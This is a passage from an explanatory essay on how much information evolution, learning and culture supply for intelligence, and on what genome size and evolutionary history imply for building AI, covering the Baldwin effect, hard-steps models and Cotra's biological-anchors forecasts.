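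A 3,500-fold compression is far short of the 600,000-fold that a brain would need, but larger networks can be compressed more. Each unit's label takes ten binary digits in a network of a thousand units and only twenty in a network of a million, which has a million times as many possible connections. This doesn't show that a brain-sized network built this way would do anything useful. The training was also unlike evolution, because what the large network learned went straight back into its "genome", whereas animals can't write what they learn into their DNA.

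Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, extended the method to memory networks built from a chain of identical modules. They trained a small network to generate the connections between modules, and added a module each time the task required remembering one more digit. With direct training, each new module of 80 units added 6,400 connections to learn, but the small network stayed nearly the same size however long the chain grew.

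Animals also have to function while their brains are growing. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026) evolved small networks that wired up a simulated nervous system at different ages. One version of the nervous system was modelled on a young fish. Small networks evolved at a single age generally failed at other ages, but those evolved at three ages usually also worked at the ages in between, even though the wiring changed substantially.

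*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a compact genome were 8.4 times as likely to be competent as randomly wired ones. The comparison is rough because the random networks also had a different spread of connection strengths.

### How much can a person learn?

Experience can supply much of what the genome leaves out. Zheng and Meister estimate that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits per second. An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist processes about 10 bits per second. Memory champions reach similar rates. One memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards, which takes 226 bits to specify, in under 13 seconds, or about 18 bits per second.

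Twenty years of 16-hour days contain about 420 million seconds. At 10 bits per second, that is 4.2 billion bits, or about 525 megabytes. This is less than the genome's maximum capacity but at least six times the 60 to 80 megabytes it seems to hold.

The senses take in far more. Each eye has about six million cone cells, and each cone can transmit about 270 bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses together take in roughly a billion bits per second, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ bits over the same twenty years. They also estimate that all the brain's synapses could store at most 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the brain must discard nearly everything the senses take in.

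Neither figure measures knowledge. A typist can copy a contract at 10 bits per second and remember none of it by evening, and a person who hears the same story twenty times doesn't learn twenty times as much. The sensory figure is an even worse measure. Zheng and Meister illustrate this with an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, so that they saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Billions of bits reached the kittens' eyes, but a brain that had adjusted perfectly to the new range would have learned only log₂(180/40), or about two bits.

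That calculation covers only the angles of lines. A child who learns to recognise dogs has to learn how a large number of features go together, which probably takes many more bits, and much of this learning may be unconscious. Zheng and Meister know of no convincing explanation of how unconscious learning could greatly exceed 10 bits per second. But nobody has measured how much a child learns this way, so the figure of 525 megabytes is only a rough guide.

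### Discarding ideas instead of organisms

David Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that learning and natural selection work in much the same way. The same equation describes simple versions of both:

rate of change of x = x × (r − average r)

In evolution, x is the share of the population that belongs to one type, and r is that type's fitness. In learning, x is how often an animal tries an action, and r is the action's reward. Suppose a child trying to open a jar twists the lid on half the attempts and pulls it on the other half. If twisting works half the time and pulling never works, the average reward is 0.25. Twisting does better than this average, so the child twists more often and eventually stops pulling.

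Learning eliminates ideas rather than organisms. For selection to find the best of 1,024 types, a gain of ten bits, the other 1,023 must disappear from the population. A learner can discard 1,023 bad ideas and survive. Krakauer concludes that learning escapes the limit on how fast genomes can gain information. He takes that limit to be Eigen's error threshold, which is too strict for sexual species, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it. Learning is also faster, since a child can try dozens of ideas in an afternoon, while each round of selection takes a generation.

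In Krakauer's account, learned behaviour can't be more complex than the rewards that shape it. If every way of handling a jar worked equally well, there would be nothing to learn about handling jars. Similarly, a genome can't gain more information about its environment than the environment contains.

This limit on information only weakly limits ability. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page, and the reward is a win or a loss. Zador points out that an instruction to find the network that plays Go best, given the rules, is a very short way to specify a strong player. The player's strategies contain little information beyond the rules and the method of search, but finding them takes an enormous amount of practice.

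Organisms can also make their environments more complex. Krakauer imagines a bird whose nest favours some new trait in its descendants. That trait leads to a better nest, which favours another trait, and so on. He calls this speculative, but people do something similar when they build schools and write books, which give their children more to learn from.

### Twenty switches

Learning can also change what selection puts into the genome. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated this with a simulation. Each organism had 20 possible brain connections, each controlled by one gene, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations was useful. At the start, a quarter of the genes set their connections correctly, a quarter set them wrongly and half left them open. Each of the 1,000 organisms guessed its open settings up to 1,000 times, stopping if it found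 the right combination. Organisms that found it sooner had more offspring.

Fitness ranged from 1 for an organism that never succeeded to 20 for one born with every connection right. An organism with ten right genes and ten left open to learning had 1,024 combinations to try, and its average fitness was about 8. With fifteen right and five open, it had 32 combinations to try, and the average rose to about 19. Selection could therefore favour organisms that were partly right, whereas without learning, an organism with 19 correct connections would do no better than one with none.

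The population solved the problem in fewer than 50 generations. Nothing the organisms learned passed into their genes, but wrong genes disappeared and right ones became more common. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Many genes stayed open because the organisms could guess the last few settings so quickly that setting them genetically gave little advantage. Learning therefore reduced the number of bits that selection had to supply.

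Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) showed in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* that populations in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation can solve the problem without learning, although Hinton and Nowlan had reported that they never did. They ran 100 simulations, each with 1,000 organisms that couldn't learn and with right and wrong genes equally common at the start. In 14 of them, the population solved the problem within 150 generations. With about 10,000 organisms, success was almost certain. They also found that the learners' success depended on how the simulation's parameters were chosen. With 30 connections and still only 1,000 guesses, learners would need more than 1,000 generations.

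Learning is therefore not essential for solving this kind of problem, though it can let a smaller population solve it. Santos and colleagues add that biologists still have no clear example of the Baldwin effect in nature.

### Learning how to think from other people

Most of what an adult knows comes from other people, and it can include discoveries that took centuries to make. A textbook of a million letters holds about a million bits, at one bit per letter. That is nearly four times the 260,000 bits that selection could have added to the whole human genome since the split from chimpanzees, at one bit per generation. Someone could read the book in six to ten hours, by Zheng and Meister's figures for reading speed, though understanding it would take much longer.

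The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that culture also supplies some of the mechanisms we think with. In her view, children learn from other people how to imitate, how to work out what others are thinking, and how to use language. Genes provide what she calls a starter kit, which includes an interest in faces and voices, a tolerant temperament and a powerful general ability to learn. She compares the culturally learned mechanisms to reading, which relies on a brain area that becomes specialised through learning.

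Imitation is one of her best cases. In a 2016 study, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 babies repeatedly during their first nine weeks and found no good evidence that they copied facial gestures such as sticking out the tongue, although psychologists had long believed that newborns do this. There is also some evidence about understanding other minds. Deaf people in Nicaragua began creating a new sign language in the late 1970s, and its first users had few signs for thoughts and beliefs. As adults, they had trouble predicting what someone with a false belief would do, but they improved after learning more of these signs.

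The main reply is that some of these abilities develop too reliably, and from too little evidence, to be entirely learned. Language is the hardest case for Heyes. The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow studied deaf children whose hearing parents didn't sign. The children invented their own gestures and combined them in consistent orders. Their gestures had more structure than their parents' gestures did, so the children can't have copied that structure from anyone around them.

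Another objection follows from the Baldwin effect. If a way of thinking has been useful for thousands of generations, selection should have made at least part of it innate. Heyes answers that these mechanisms have to keep up with cultures that change faster than genes can. Hinton and Nowlan's simulation also gives her some support, since selection left settings to be learned when learning them was easy. Her theory is more convincing for imitation than for language, and it could be right about some mechanisms and wrong about others.

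If she is even partly right, selection had to supply less information than we would guess from a list of human mental abilities. When every child learns a mechanism from other people, the genome only has to supply enough ability to learn it.

### What the genetic limits apply to

The limits on selection apply to what a person inherits, including the rules for wiring the brain, the inborn links between needs and rewards, and the ways experience changes neural connections. These limits don't restrict what an adult can do. For example, a child from a family that has never had a pilot can still become one.

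Inheritance still determines what an animal can learn from experience. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. For nine months they treated the two as similarly as they could. Gua learned to respond to many spoken requests, at first faster than the boy did, but never learned to speak. A chimpanzee's vocal tract is poorly suited to speech, so her failure to speak is not clear evidence about her intelligence. But no chimpanzee has learned algebra either, and more lessons would be unlikely to help. Selection may have added few bits to the human genome since the split from chimpanzees, but without them people could not learn algebra from a textbook.

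## Does a short genetic specification make AI easy to build?

An engineer who wanted a machine to learn as children do would need a substitute for the design that children inherit. Several writers have argued that this design is short enough for people to find. Yudkowsky, for example, wrote in the comments under *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* that the brain's core learning algorithms must fit in 25 megabytes, but later withdrew that figure.

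The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached the same number in 2010 through a different calculation. He put the whole genome at about 800 million bytes and estimated that compression would shrink it to 50 million. If half of that describes the brain, the brain's design takes 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code.

The physicist Eric Baum worked out the idea in more detail in *What is Thought?* (2004), arguing that the mind is a compact program in our DNA. He estimated its length at 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, according to Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*. But he expected AI to be harder to build than most researchers thought, because evolution had done an enormous amount of work to find the program.

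The full argument has five steps:

1. Selection could put only a limited amount of information into the human genome.
2. The inborn part of general intelligence therefore has a short genetic specification.
3. A computer program of similar length could do the same job.
4. Engineers can find that program, or another that works as well.
5. They can therefore build AI, probably before long.

Estimates of the genome's functional content support the first two steps, if "short" means tens of megabytes for the whole organism. The third and fourth steps are much more doubtful.

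### What reads the genome

The biologist PZ Myers rejects the third step in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He argues that the genome holds a set of molecular tools and some rules for using them, and that the brain comes from billions of cells responding to one another as they grow. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which Kurzweil's arithmetic would reduce to about 12 bytes. RHEB helps control how fast cells multiply by interacting with several other proteins. Biologists had to learn this from experiments because they could not work it out from the sequence. Myers concludes that anyone who started from the genome would have to simulate all of development.

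Part of this dispute was a misunderstanding. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) points out that both men agree nobody can work out the brain's design by examining the genome, and that Kurzweil denied ever claiming otherwise. The remaining question is whether the genome's size limits how complicated the brain's design can be.

Myers's objection is easier to assess in terms of description length. The length of a description depends on the language. A program that solves a set of linear equations is a small project in BASIC and a single line in Octave, a language designed for such problems. Mathematicians express the relationship as

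length in language A ≤ length in language B + c

where c is the length of an interpreter, a program written in A that can run anything written in B. Here A is an ordinary programming language and B is DNA as a cell reads it. The interpreter would have to describe the relevant chemistry and whatever an embryo gets from outside its own DNA. If c were ten gigabytes, the shortness of the genome would tell us very little about the length of a computer program.

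Nobody has measured c, but there are reasons to think it is fairly small. The genome contains the instructions for the cell's own reading machinery, so its length already includes most of the interpreter. The laws of physics are short to write down, although simulating a growing embryo from them would take an impossible amount of computing. That leaves the structure of the egg and the conditions in the womb. A commenter under *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, an essay by the blogger Malmesbury, would be surprised if the difference exceeded 1 to 10 megabytes, but this is only a guess.

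Another commenter there gives a better answer to Myers, using the video game Minecraft, which generates a landscape from a short number called a seed. If we want a particular arrangement of blocks at a particular place, and the arrangement takes 100 bits to specify, we would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ seeds to find one that produces it. The program that turns seeds into landscapes is complicated, but that doesn't make the arrangement we want any more likely.

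The same applies to proteins. Random DNA makes random proteins, which fold in complicated ways and do nothing useful. Mammals have an inborn connection between two groups of neurons that makes a malnourished animal spend less energy on keeping warm. Many similar connections would be useless or harmful, so the DNA must somehow specify this one. Even if we can't read that instruction, it takes up some of the genome's limited space.

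This answer works only for structure that chemistry would be unlikely to produce without selection. Some useful structure requires almost no extra selection. *Project to Build Programs that Understand* (Baum, 2008) describes how a limb grows. The genome has no separate plans for the muscles, nerves and blood vessels. Muscle cells attach to whatever bones are there, nerves find the muscles, and blood vessels grow towards tissue that is short of oxygen. A programmer could write similar rules just as briefly, but the computer would then have to do all the searching that the cells do. An embryo therefore saves the genome a lot of computation and a smaller amount of information.

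A growing child also gets structure from the world. Commenters on Malmesbury's essay compare the genome to the code that trains an AI model. That code is usually tiny compared with the trained model, whose learned numbers can fill terabytes. The third step is therefore plausible only for a program that can learn, and engineers must also give it something to learn from. They have an advantage here because people have already written down much of what they know.

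The 33 kilobytes that selection could have added in the human line since the split from chimpanzees, at one bit per generation, are in effect a set of changes to an ape. *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* suggests that a genome could contain instructions such as "copy the structure of region X to region Y", which specify a complicated circuit in very few bits but are useful only to a brain that already has region X. An engineer who has no ape brain to change needs the longer description, which runs to megabytes, or some substitute for the older parts.

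### Short programs can be hard to find

A modern encryption key may be only 16 bytes long, yet nobody can find one by guessing. There are 2¹²⁸ possibilities, and a key with 127 of its 128 bits right is as useless as any other wrong key. So the fourth step doesn't follow from the third, because a short program can still be impossible to find by guessing.

Palermo quotes Baum's rough estimate that evolution tested 10³⁵ creatures on the way to humans. That is about 2¹¹⁶, so a blind search of that size could find a string of about 116 bits, which is less than 15 bytes. Baum's 2008 paper cites 10⁴⁴ creatures, which extends the string only to 146 bits. A blind search for 80 million bits would have needed a number of trials that is 24 million digits long.

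Evolution managed because partly right designs were already useful. Consider a combination lock with ten wheels, each with ten digits. There are ten billion combinations, but if each wheel clicks when it reaches its digit, we need at most 100 tries. In general, suppose a design has n bits, and we get no feedback until a block of b bits is completely right. The number of tries is then about

(n/b) × 2^b

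For a design of 80 million bits, this gives:

| Bits that must be right together | Tries needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 160 million |
| 20 | 4 × 10¹² |
| 100 | 10³⁶ |
| 1,000 | 10³⁰⁶ |
| 80 million | 10^24,000,000 |

Doubling the length of the whole design doubles the work, and adding just one bit to every block nearly doubles it. Difficulty therefore depends mostly on the largest jump that has to happen without feedback, and we can't infer the size of that jump from the number of bits in the genome.

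Evolution may also have made its own search easier. Baum gives the example of a fruit fly in which one small mutation produces an extra pair of wings. The fly's genome has reusable instructions for building wings, so a random change can produce a complete wing in a new place, whereas a random change to an ordinary computer program usually breaks it.

In 2008 Baum called it hopeless either to simulate evolution or to write an intelligent program by hand. One reason was that finding the most compact program that fits a set of data is usually NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. But some NP-hard problems are easy in practice, and engineers don't need the most compact program. When they train a neural network, they calculate which way to adjust each of its millions or billions of numbers to reduce its errors, and adjust them all at once. The resulting program can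 be much longer than the genome and still handle problems that weren't in its training data.

Malmesbury goes further and argues that shortness makes living things harder to copy. Microsoft Word takes up 2.1 gigabytes, while the useful part of the human genome takes up about 155 megabytes, counting both copies. Engineers can build a working artificial kidney, but not one that assembles itself from a single cell using instructions that short. Commenters reply that programmers seldom try to save space but can when they want to. One group fitted a three-dimensional shooting game into less than 100 kilobytes.

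For AI, a short specification matters less than engineers' freedom to be wasteful. A short specification guarantees that some minimum share of random programs will work, but that minimum is too small to be of practical use. If one working program has k bits, then at least one in 2^k random programs will work, because any longer program that begins with those k bits can do the same thing. For a 25-megabyte program, that is one in a number with 60 million digits.

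### From evolution's success to ours

Evolution's success may be better evidence than the length of its product. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, call this the argument from problem difficulty. Evolution produced human intelligence, so producing it can't be very hard for an evolutionary process. If so, it shouldn't be extremely hard for engineers, and they will probably do it before long. (A second version proposes that engineers rerun evolution on computers, which depends on how much computing power that would take.)

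Evidence about what evolution can do needs a separate argument before it applies to engineers. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution and relatively easy for a modern civilisation. Evolution can test huge numbers of small changes over millions of years. People have fewer trials, but they can plan, use theories and accept a design that gets worse before it gets better. Evolution has invented a freely rotating wheel only three times, by the count in Yudkowsky's 2007 post.

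Evolution was also inefficient as a way to produce intelligence. Much of the selection was for other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept occurring. The disadvantages of a larger brain could also cancel its benefits. Shulman and Bostrom note that engineers could select for intelligence alone, using a series of gradually harder tests.

Other things are easy for evolution but hard for us. No engineer can build a butterfly that feeds, flies and reproduces. In such cases, evolution has the advantage of running a vast number of trials and testing every design in the real world without extra work. If intelligence is like the butterfly, the fact that it evolved doesn't show that we can build it soon.

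The comparison with butterflies is probably too pessimistic, because much of what makes an insect hard to build has little to do with thinking. An AI doesn't need to digest food, repair its own cells or grow from an egg, but this removes only some of the work. Shulman and Bostrom stress that confidence in engineers has to come from evidence about engineering, not from the history of evolution.

### Was Earth lucky?

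The argument from problem difficulty also depends on Earth's history being fairly typical. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. In the other, it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In both cases, everyone who wonders which is true lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only worlds containing observers can be observed.

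People could have evolved on a planet without echolocation, so finding it in bats here is evidence about how common it is. If we initially think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets like ours, its presence here makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. We can't reason this way about intelligence, or about anything that intelligence required.

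Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this, and they have proposed two main rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is also evidence for theories on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and 1,000 if it lands tails. You wake up in one of these rooms and see a number between 1 and 10 on the door. Under the self-sampling rule, heads and tails were equally likely before you saw the number. Everyone has a number that low if the coin landed heads, but only 1 per cent do if it landed tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication rule, tails started out 100 times as likely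 as heads because 100 times as many people would exist. Seeing the room number cancels this difference, so heads and tails are now equally likely.

If we apply the self-sampling rule to all members of evolved civilisations, our existence alone is not evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, because all of them find that it evolved on their planet either way. The self-indication rule strongly favours the theory that intelligence evolves easily. If that theory is true, there should be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, so the rule multiplies the odds of the easy theory over the hard one by that factor. Even if other evidence favoured the hard theory by a trillion trillion to one, it would make almost no difference.

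The self-indication rule therefore makes it almost certain that intelligence wasn't extremely hard to evolve. (It doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, because most civilisations would then have appeared earlier in their planets' history than ours did.) The rule is suspect because it settles a question in biology by counting observers. It also implies that if there is any chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does. The case for easy intelligence is stronger if it doesn't depend on this rule.

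### Luck measured in bits

Luck can supply information that selection did not. By Kimura's definition, odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ provide

log₂ 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3,322 bits

or about 415 bytes. The self-indication rule in effect cancels luck bit for bit, since it makes a theory less likely by exactly the factor of luck that the theory requires. The self-sampling rule, applied to civilisations, leaves all 3,322 bits available.

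The limits on how much information selection can add are averages over the courses evolution might take. An unusually lucky planet can exceed them, but only by about the number of bits that its luck amounts to. Luck of 1 in 10^1000 amounts to about 415 bytes, which would raise the strict limit of 33 kilobytes since the split from chimpanzees by little more than 1 per cent. That is negligible compared with a genome that holds tens of megabytes, so even this much luck can't explain where a long genetic specification came from.

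A short genetic specification could, however, include one very hard discovery. If evolution on a planet makes T tries at a block of b bits that must all be right together, its chance of success is about T/2^b. With Baum's 10³⁵ creatures, a block of about 3,440 bits (430 bytes, roughly the length of a short paragraph) would turn up on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and engineers who had to find it by guessing would never succeed.

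A theory that needs 3,322 bits of luck must also assume that the universe extends enormously further than we can see. Estimates of the number of stars in the observable universe go up to about 10²⁴. If every one of them had a planet like Earth, the luckiest planet would have had about 80 bits of luck, or 10 bytes. Some cosmologists think the universe is infinite, so this doesn't refute the theory, but 80 bits is a more natural amount of luck to worry about.

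### What the timing can show

The date at which intelligence appeared on Earth provides some evidence about how much luck its evolution required. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared the time intelligence took to evolve with the time for which Earth can support life. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years. By current estimates Earth can support life for about 5.6 billion years in total, since the ageing Sun will evaporate the oceans in a little over a billion years. Carter saw no reason why the typical time needed to evolve intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a planet, so he thought it more likely to be much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter therefore concluded that it is probably much longer, and that most planets like ours never produce intelligent life.

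On this view, evolution had to pass a few hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than the time available on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about successes. In one successful attempt, the times are 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easiest locks still take noticeably less time, but the other three take similar amounts of time. Replacing the hardest lock with one that takes a million years on average would hardly change the times in successful attempts, so we can't infer how hard a hard step was from how long it took.

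It can show roughly how many there were. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that succeed at all, the share that finish as early as Earth did is therefore

(4.5/5.6)ⁿ

The chance of humans evolving at least as early as we did is 80 per cent if evolution needed one lucky step, 52 per cent if it needed three, and about 22 per cent if it needed seven, close to the 21 per cent that Hanson calculated. For 20 steps it is about 1 per cent. If evolution had needed hundreds of lucky steps, we would almost certainly have arrived just before the oceans boiled.

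The model also implies that at most one hard step is likely to have happened in the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last was the arrival of human intelligence. In the model, the other six are equally likely to fall anywhere in the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them falls in the last 6 million is about

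6 × 6 million ÷ 4.5 billion ≈ 0.8 per cent

So a series of flukes is unlikely to separate us from chimpanzees, but a single fluke of any size still could. There may also have been luck in the more distant past. Crows and octopuses show that fairly clever animals can evolve repeatedly from a worm-like ancestor, but that ancestor's neurons may have been an exceptionally lucky design that was easy to build on.

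Shulman and Bostrom mention a kind of luck that the timing of evolution can't reveal. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design to appear takes over and usually can't be scaled up to human intelligence. Then most planets never get past an early stage. The few that start with a design that can be scaled up develop on the usual schedule, so their inhabitants can't tell from the timing that they were lucky.

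### Objections to the hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. Carter could think of no particular reason why intelligence should have arrived late if it was easy to evolve, but Mills and colleagues suggest that the environment wasn't suitable any earlier. People can't live permanently with much less than 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of Earth's history. Before that, humans couldn't have existed, however easily intelligence evolves.

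Supporters of the model usually choose hard steps that seem to have happened only once, such as the evolution of complex cells and of animals. Mills and colleagues point out that other instances may have died out and left no trace. For example, biologists long thought that only one lineage of complex cells, over a billion years ago, had turned captured bacteria into the structures that algae and plants use for photosynthesis. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three species of this kind are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

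The first lineage to succeed may also prevent others from following. Once one group has filled the available habitats, a poorly adapted newcomer has little chance. Humans may have excluded Neanderthals in this way, though researchers still debate how Neanderthals died out. If so, having only one species that builds cities today doesn't show that its intelligence was improbable.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the model, and they acknowledge that the five most popular candidates for hard steps, from the origin of life to the origin of humans, are spaced fairly evenly through Earth's history, as it predicts. But oxygen is a reasonable alternative explanation for our late arrival, so Carter's case that intelligence is rare is weak.

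The oxygen explanation weakens the limit on recent hard steps only a little. Even if all six earlier steps had to fit into the last 400 million years, the chance that any of them happened in the last 6 million would be about 9 per cent.

### What each view of intelligence implies

General intelligence could have both a short specification and many parts. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes the mind as a system of interdependent, specialised processes at five levels, from code and the senses up to deliberation. Yudkowsky's remark about 25 megabytes, made five years later, is consistent with this description because 25 megabytes can specify a large number of parts.

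People who hold this view should expect AI to take a lot of work. Baum thinks working out each module of the mind would take at least a doctoral dissertation. If the brain's inborn design takes 6 megabytes and a typical part takes 6 kilobytes, as the table of connections between cell types in the retina does, there are about 1,000 parts. Working them all out would be a large research programme, but not an impossible one. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson argues that useful tools generally need thousands of small insights from many people, as well as a few big ones. Progress that depends on so many insights would probably be gradual.

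Engineers have less reason to worry that building AI depends on luck. Complex adaptations have to evolve gradually, so most of human intelligence must have evolved in small steps. The timing of its evolution also makes a long series of lucky accidents unlikely. Engineers may be unable to reproduce those steps, but they have some reason to think that no single part was extremely hard to find.

If intelligence is one simple mechanism, scaled up, AI progress could be faster, but it is also more likely that evolution found the mechanism by luck. The length of the specification limits how much luck was needed, because finding a mechanism that takes k bits to specify can't require more than k bits of luck. About 2.6 billion individuals have lived in the human line since the split from chimpanzees, if the population averaged 10,000 over 260,000 generations. That many tries could find a block of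 about 31 bits without any special luck. The change that made the gene ARHGAP11B work took about ten bits. If a few such changes turned an ape's brain into ours, and each helped a little, evolution didn't need much luck.

That mechanism is simple only as an addition to an ape's brain. Engineers who hope to use it must first reproduce what the ape already had, or show that a large enough learning system can do without it. Shulman warns that human-level AI might then arrive with little notice, because an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities could be only a small change away from one with ours. Baum thinks even this change may be unnecessary, because he attributes most of the difference between human and chimpanzee intelligence to what people teach one another through language.

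Even if the human line made one extremely lucky discovery, engineers don't have to repeat the search. Every living person has a copy of the result, and neuroscientists can study it directly. Recognising it among 86 billion neurons may still be hard, but that is a different problem from guessing 3,440 bits.

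## What have forecasts drawn from evolution and the genome predicted, and how do they stand now?

Engineers who can't work out the brain's design could in principle rerun evolution on a computer and wait for a design to appear. In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast that computer would have to be. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used similar estimates to forecast when powerful AI would arrive. AI has since advanced much faster than her forecast implied, mainly for reasons unrelated to biology.

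### Rerunning evolution

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons, because they expected most of the computing to go into simulating nervous systems. They gave each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which makes 10²⁴, and multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would have to run a billion times faster than life does. It would therefore need

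operations per second = 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × c = 10³⁴ × c

where c is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to simulate one neuron for one second. A simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000. The most detailed models take up to about 10¹⁰, and models that treat groups of neurons as units might need only one.

These inputs give a range of 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom published 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, so their lower figure seems to be a thousand times too low. They also wrote that a century of progress would not make computers fast enough. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10¹⁶, and at the rate they assumed, a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years, the top speed would reach about 10³¹ in a century. Their conclusion therefore holds if the lower figure is 10³⁴, but not if it is the 10³¹ they published. A cluster of 100,000 of the AI chips in wide use in 2025 can run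 at roughly 10²⁰, which is still far below both lower figures.

An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste, and Shulman and Bostrom thought this might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The computation still required would then range from 10⁹ operations per second, which a phone can do (the low estimate less 25 orders of magnitude), to 10³⁹, which no foreseeable computer can do (the high estimate less 5). This range is too wide to predict when AI will arrive. It also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) adds that evolution depends partly on chance, so engineers might need many runs to get one success.

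### The genome anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated the computation by comparing training with biology in six ways, and she called each comparison an anchor. Four of them use the formula

training operations = F × H × D

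F is the number of operations the model performs while taking in as much data as a person does in one second. H, the horizon, is how many of these seconds of experience it takes to find out whether a change to the model has helped. D is the number of data points training needs. It grows roughly as P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts).

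The genome anchor sets P at 750 million, one parameter for each byte of the human genome's capacity. Evolution searched among compact genomes rather than all possible brains, and perhaps engineers can do the same. Cotra set F at 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the human brain. She set H at about five years, or 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds, because evolution needs a generation to test a change. Her median total was 3 × 10³³ operations, which implies about 1.7 billion data points, each covering about five years of experience.

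She gave this anchor a weight of 10 per cent. A model this compact would have to perform over ten million operations per parameter every second, while ordinary networks need at most about a thousand, and nobody knew how to design such a model. She also had doubts because the mouse genome is about as large as ours. By the same formula, a model with a mouse-sized brain that could pick up new video games would have cost only about $2 million to train in 2020, but researchers had tried to build models that learned like this and failed.

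The amount of information in the genome affects the result surprisingly little, and much less than the horizon does. Selection seems to control at most 60 to 80 of the genome's 750 megabytes, and the brain's share may be only a few megabytes. Setting P at 6 million, which is 125 times smaller, cuts the total by a factor of 125^0.8, or about 48. Reducing the horizon from five years to one hour cuts it by a factor of nearly 50,000.

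### The evolution anchor

Cotra's other evolutionary estimate counts all the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Most animals are tiny, so she assumed that our average ancestor was like a nematode worm, with a nervous system that performs about 10,000 operations per second, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. The total is

10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ operations

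Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give almost the same total, 3 × 10⁴¹, if simulating a neuron takes one operation per second.

Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10 per cent too, and she also used it as a ceiling. She thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that 10⁴¹ operations or fewer would be enough, even with the methods of 2020. She pointed out that AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft II, was trained with less computation than all the world's animals perform in one second, yet was far more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

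Cotra combined the anchors with projections of computing prices, spending and better training methods. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the report gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031, a 50 per cent chance by 2052 and an almost 80 per cent chance by 2100.

### Objections and replies

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) objects that all the anchors depend on one narrow estimate, that a synapse does about one operation each time it fires. If it does 1,000, the genome and evolution anchors rise a thousandfold. The anchors based on ordinary neural networks rise about 250,000-fold, because a network that performs more operations also has more parameters and so needs more data.

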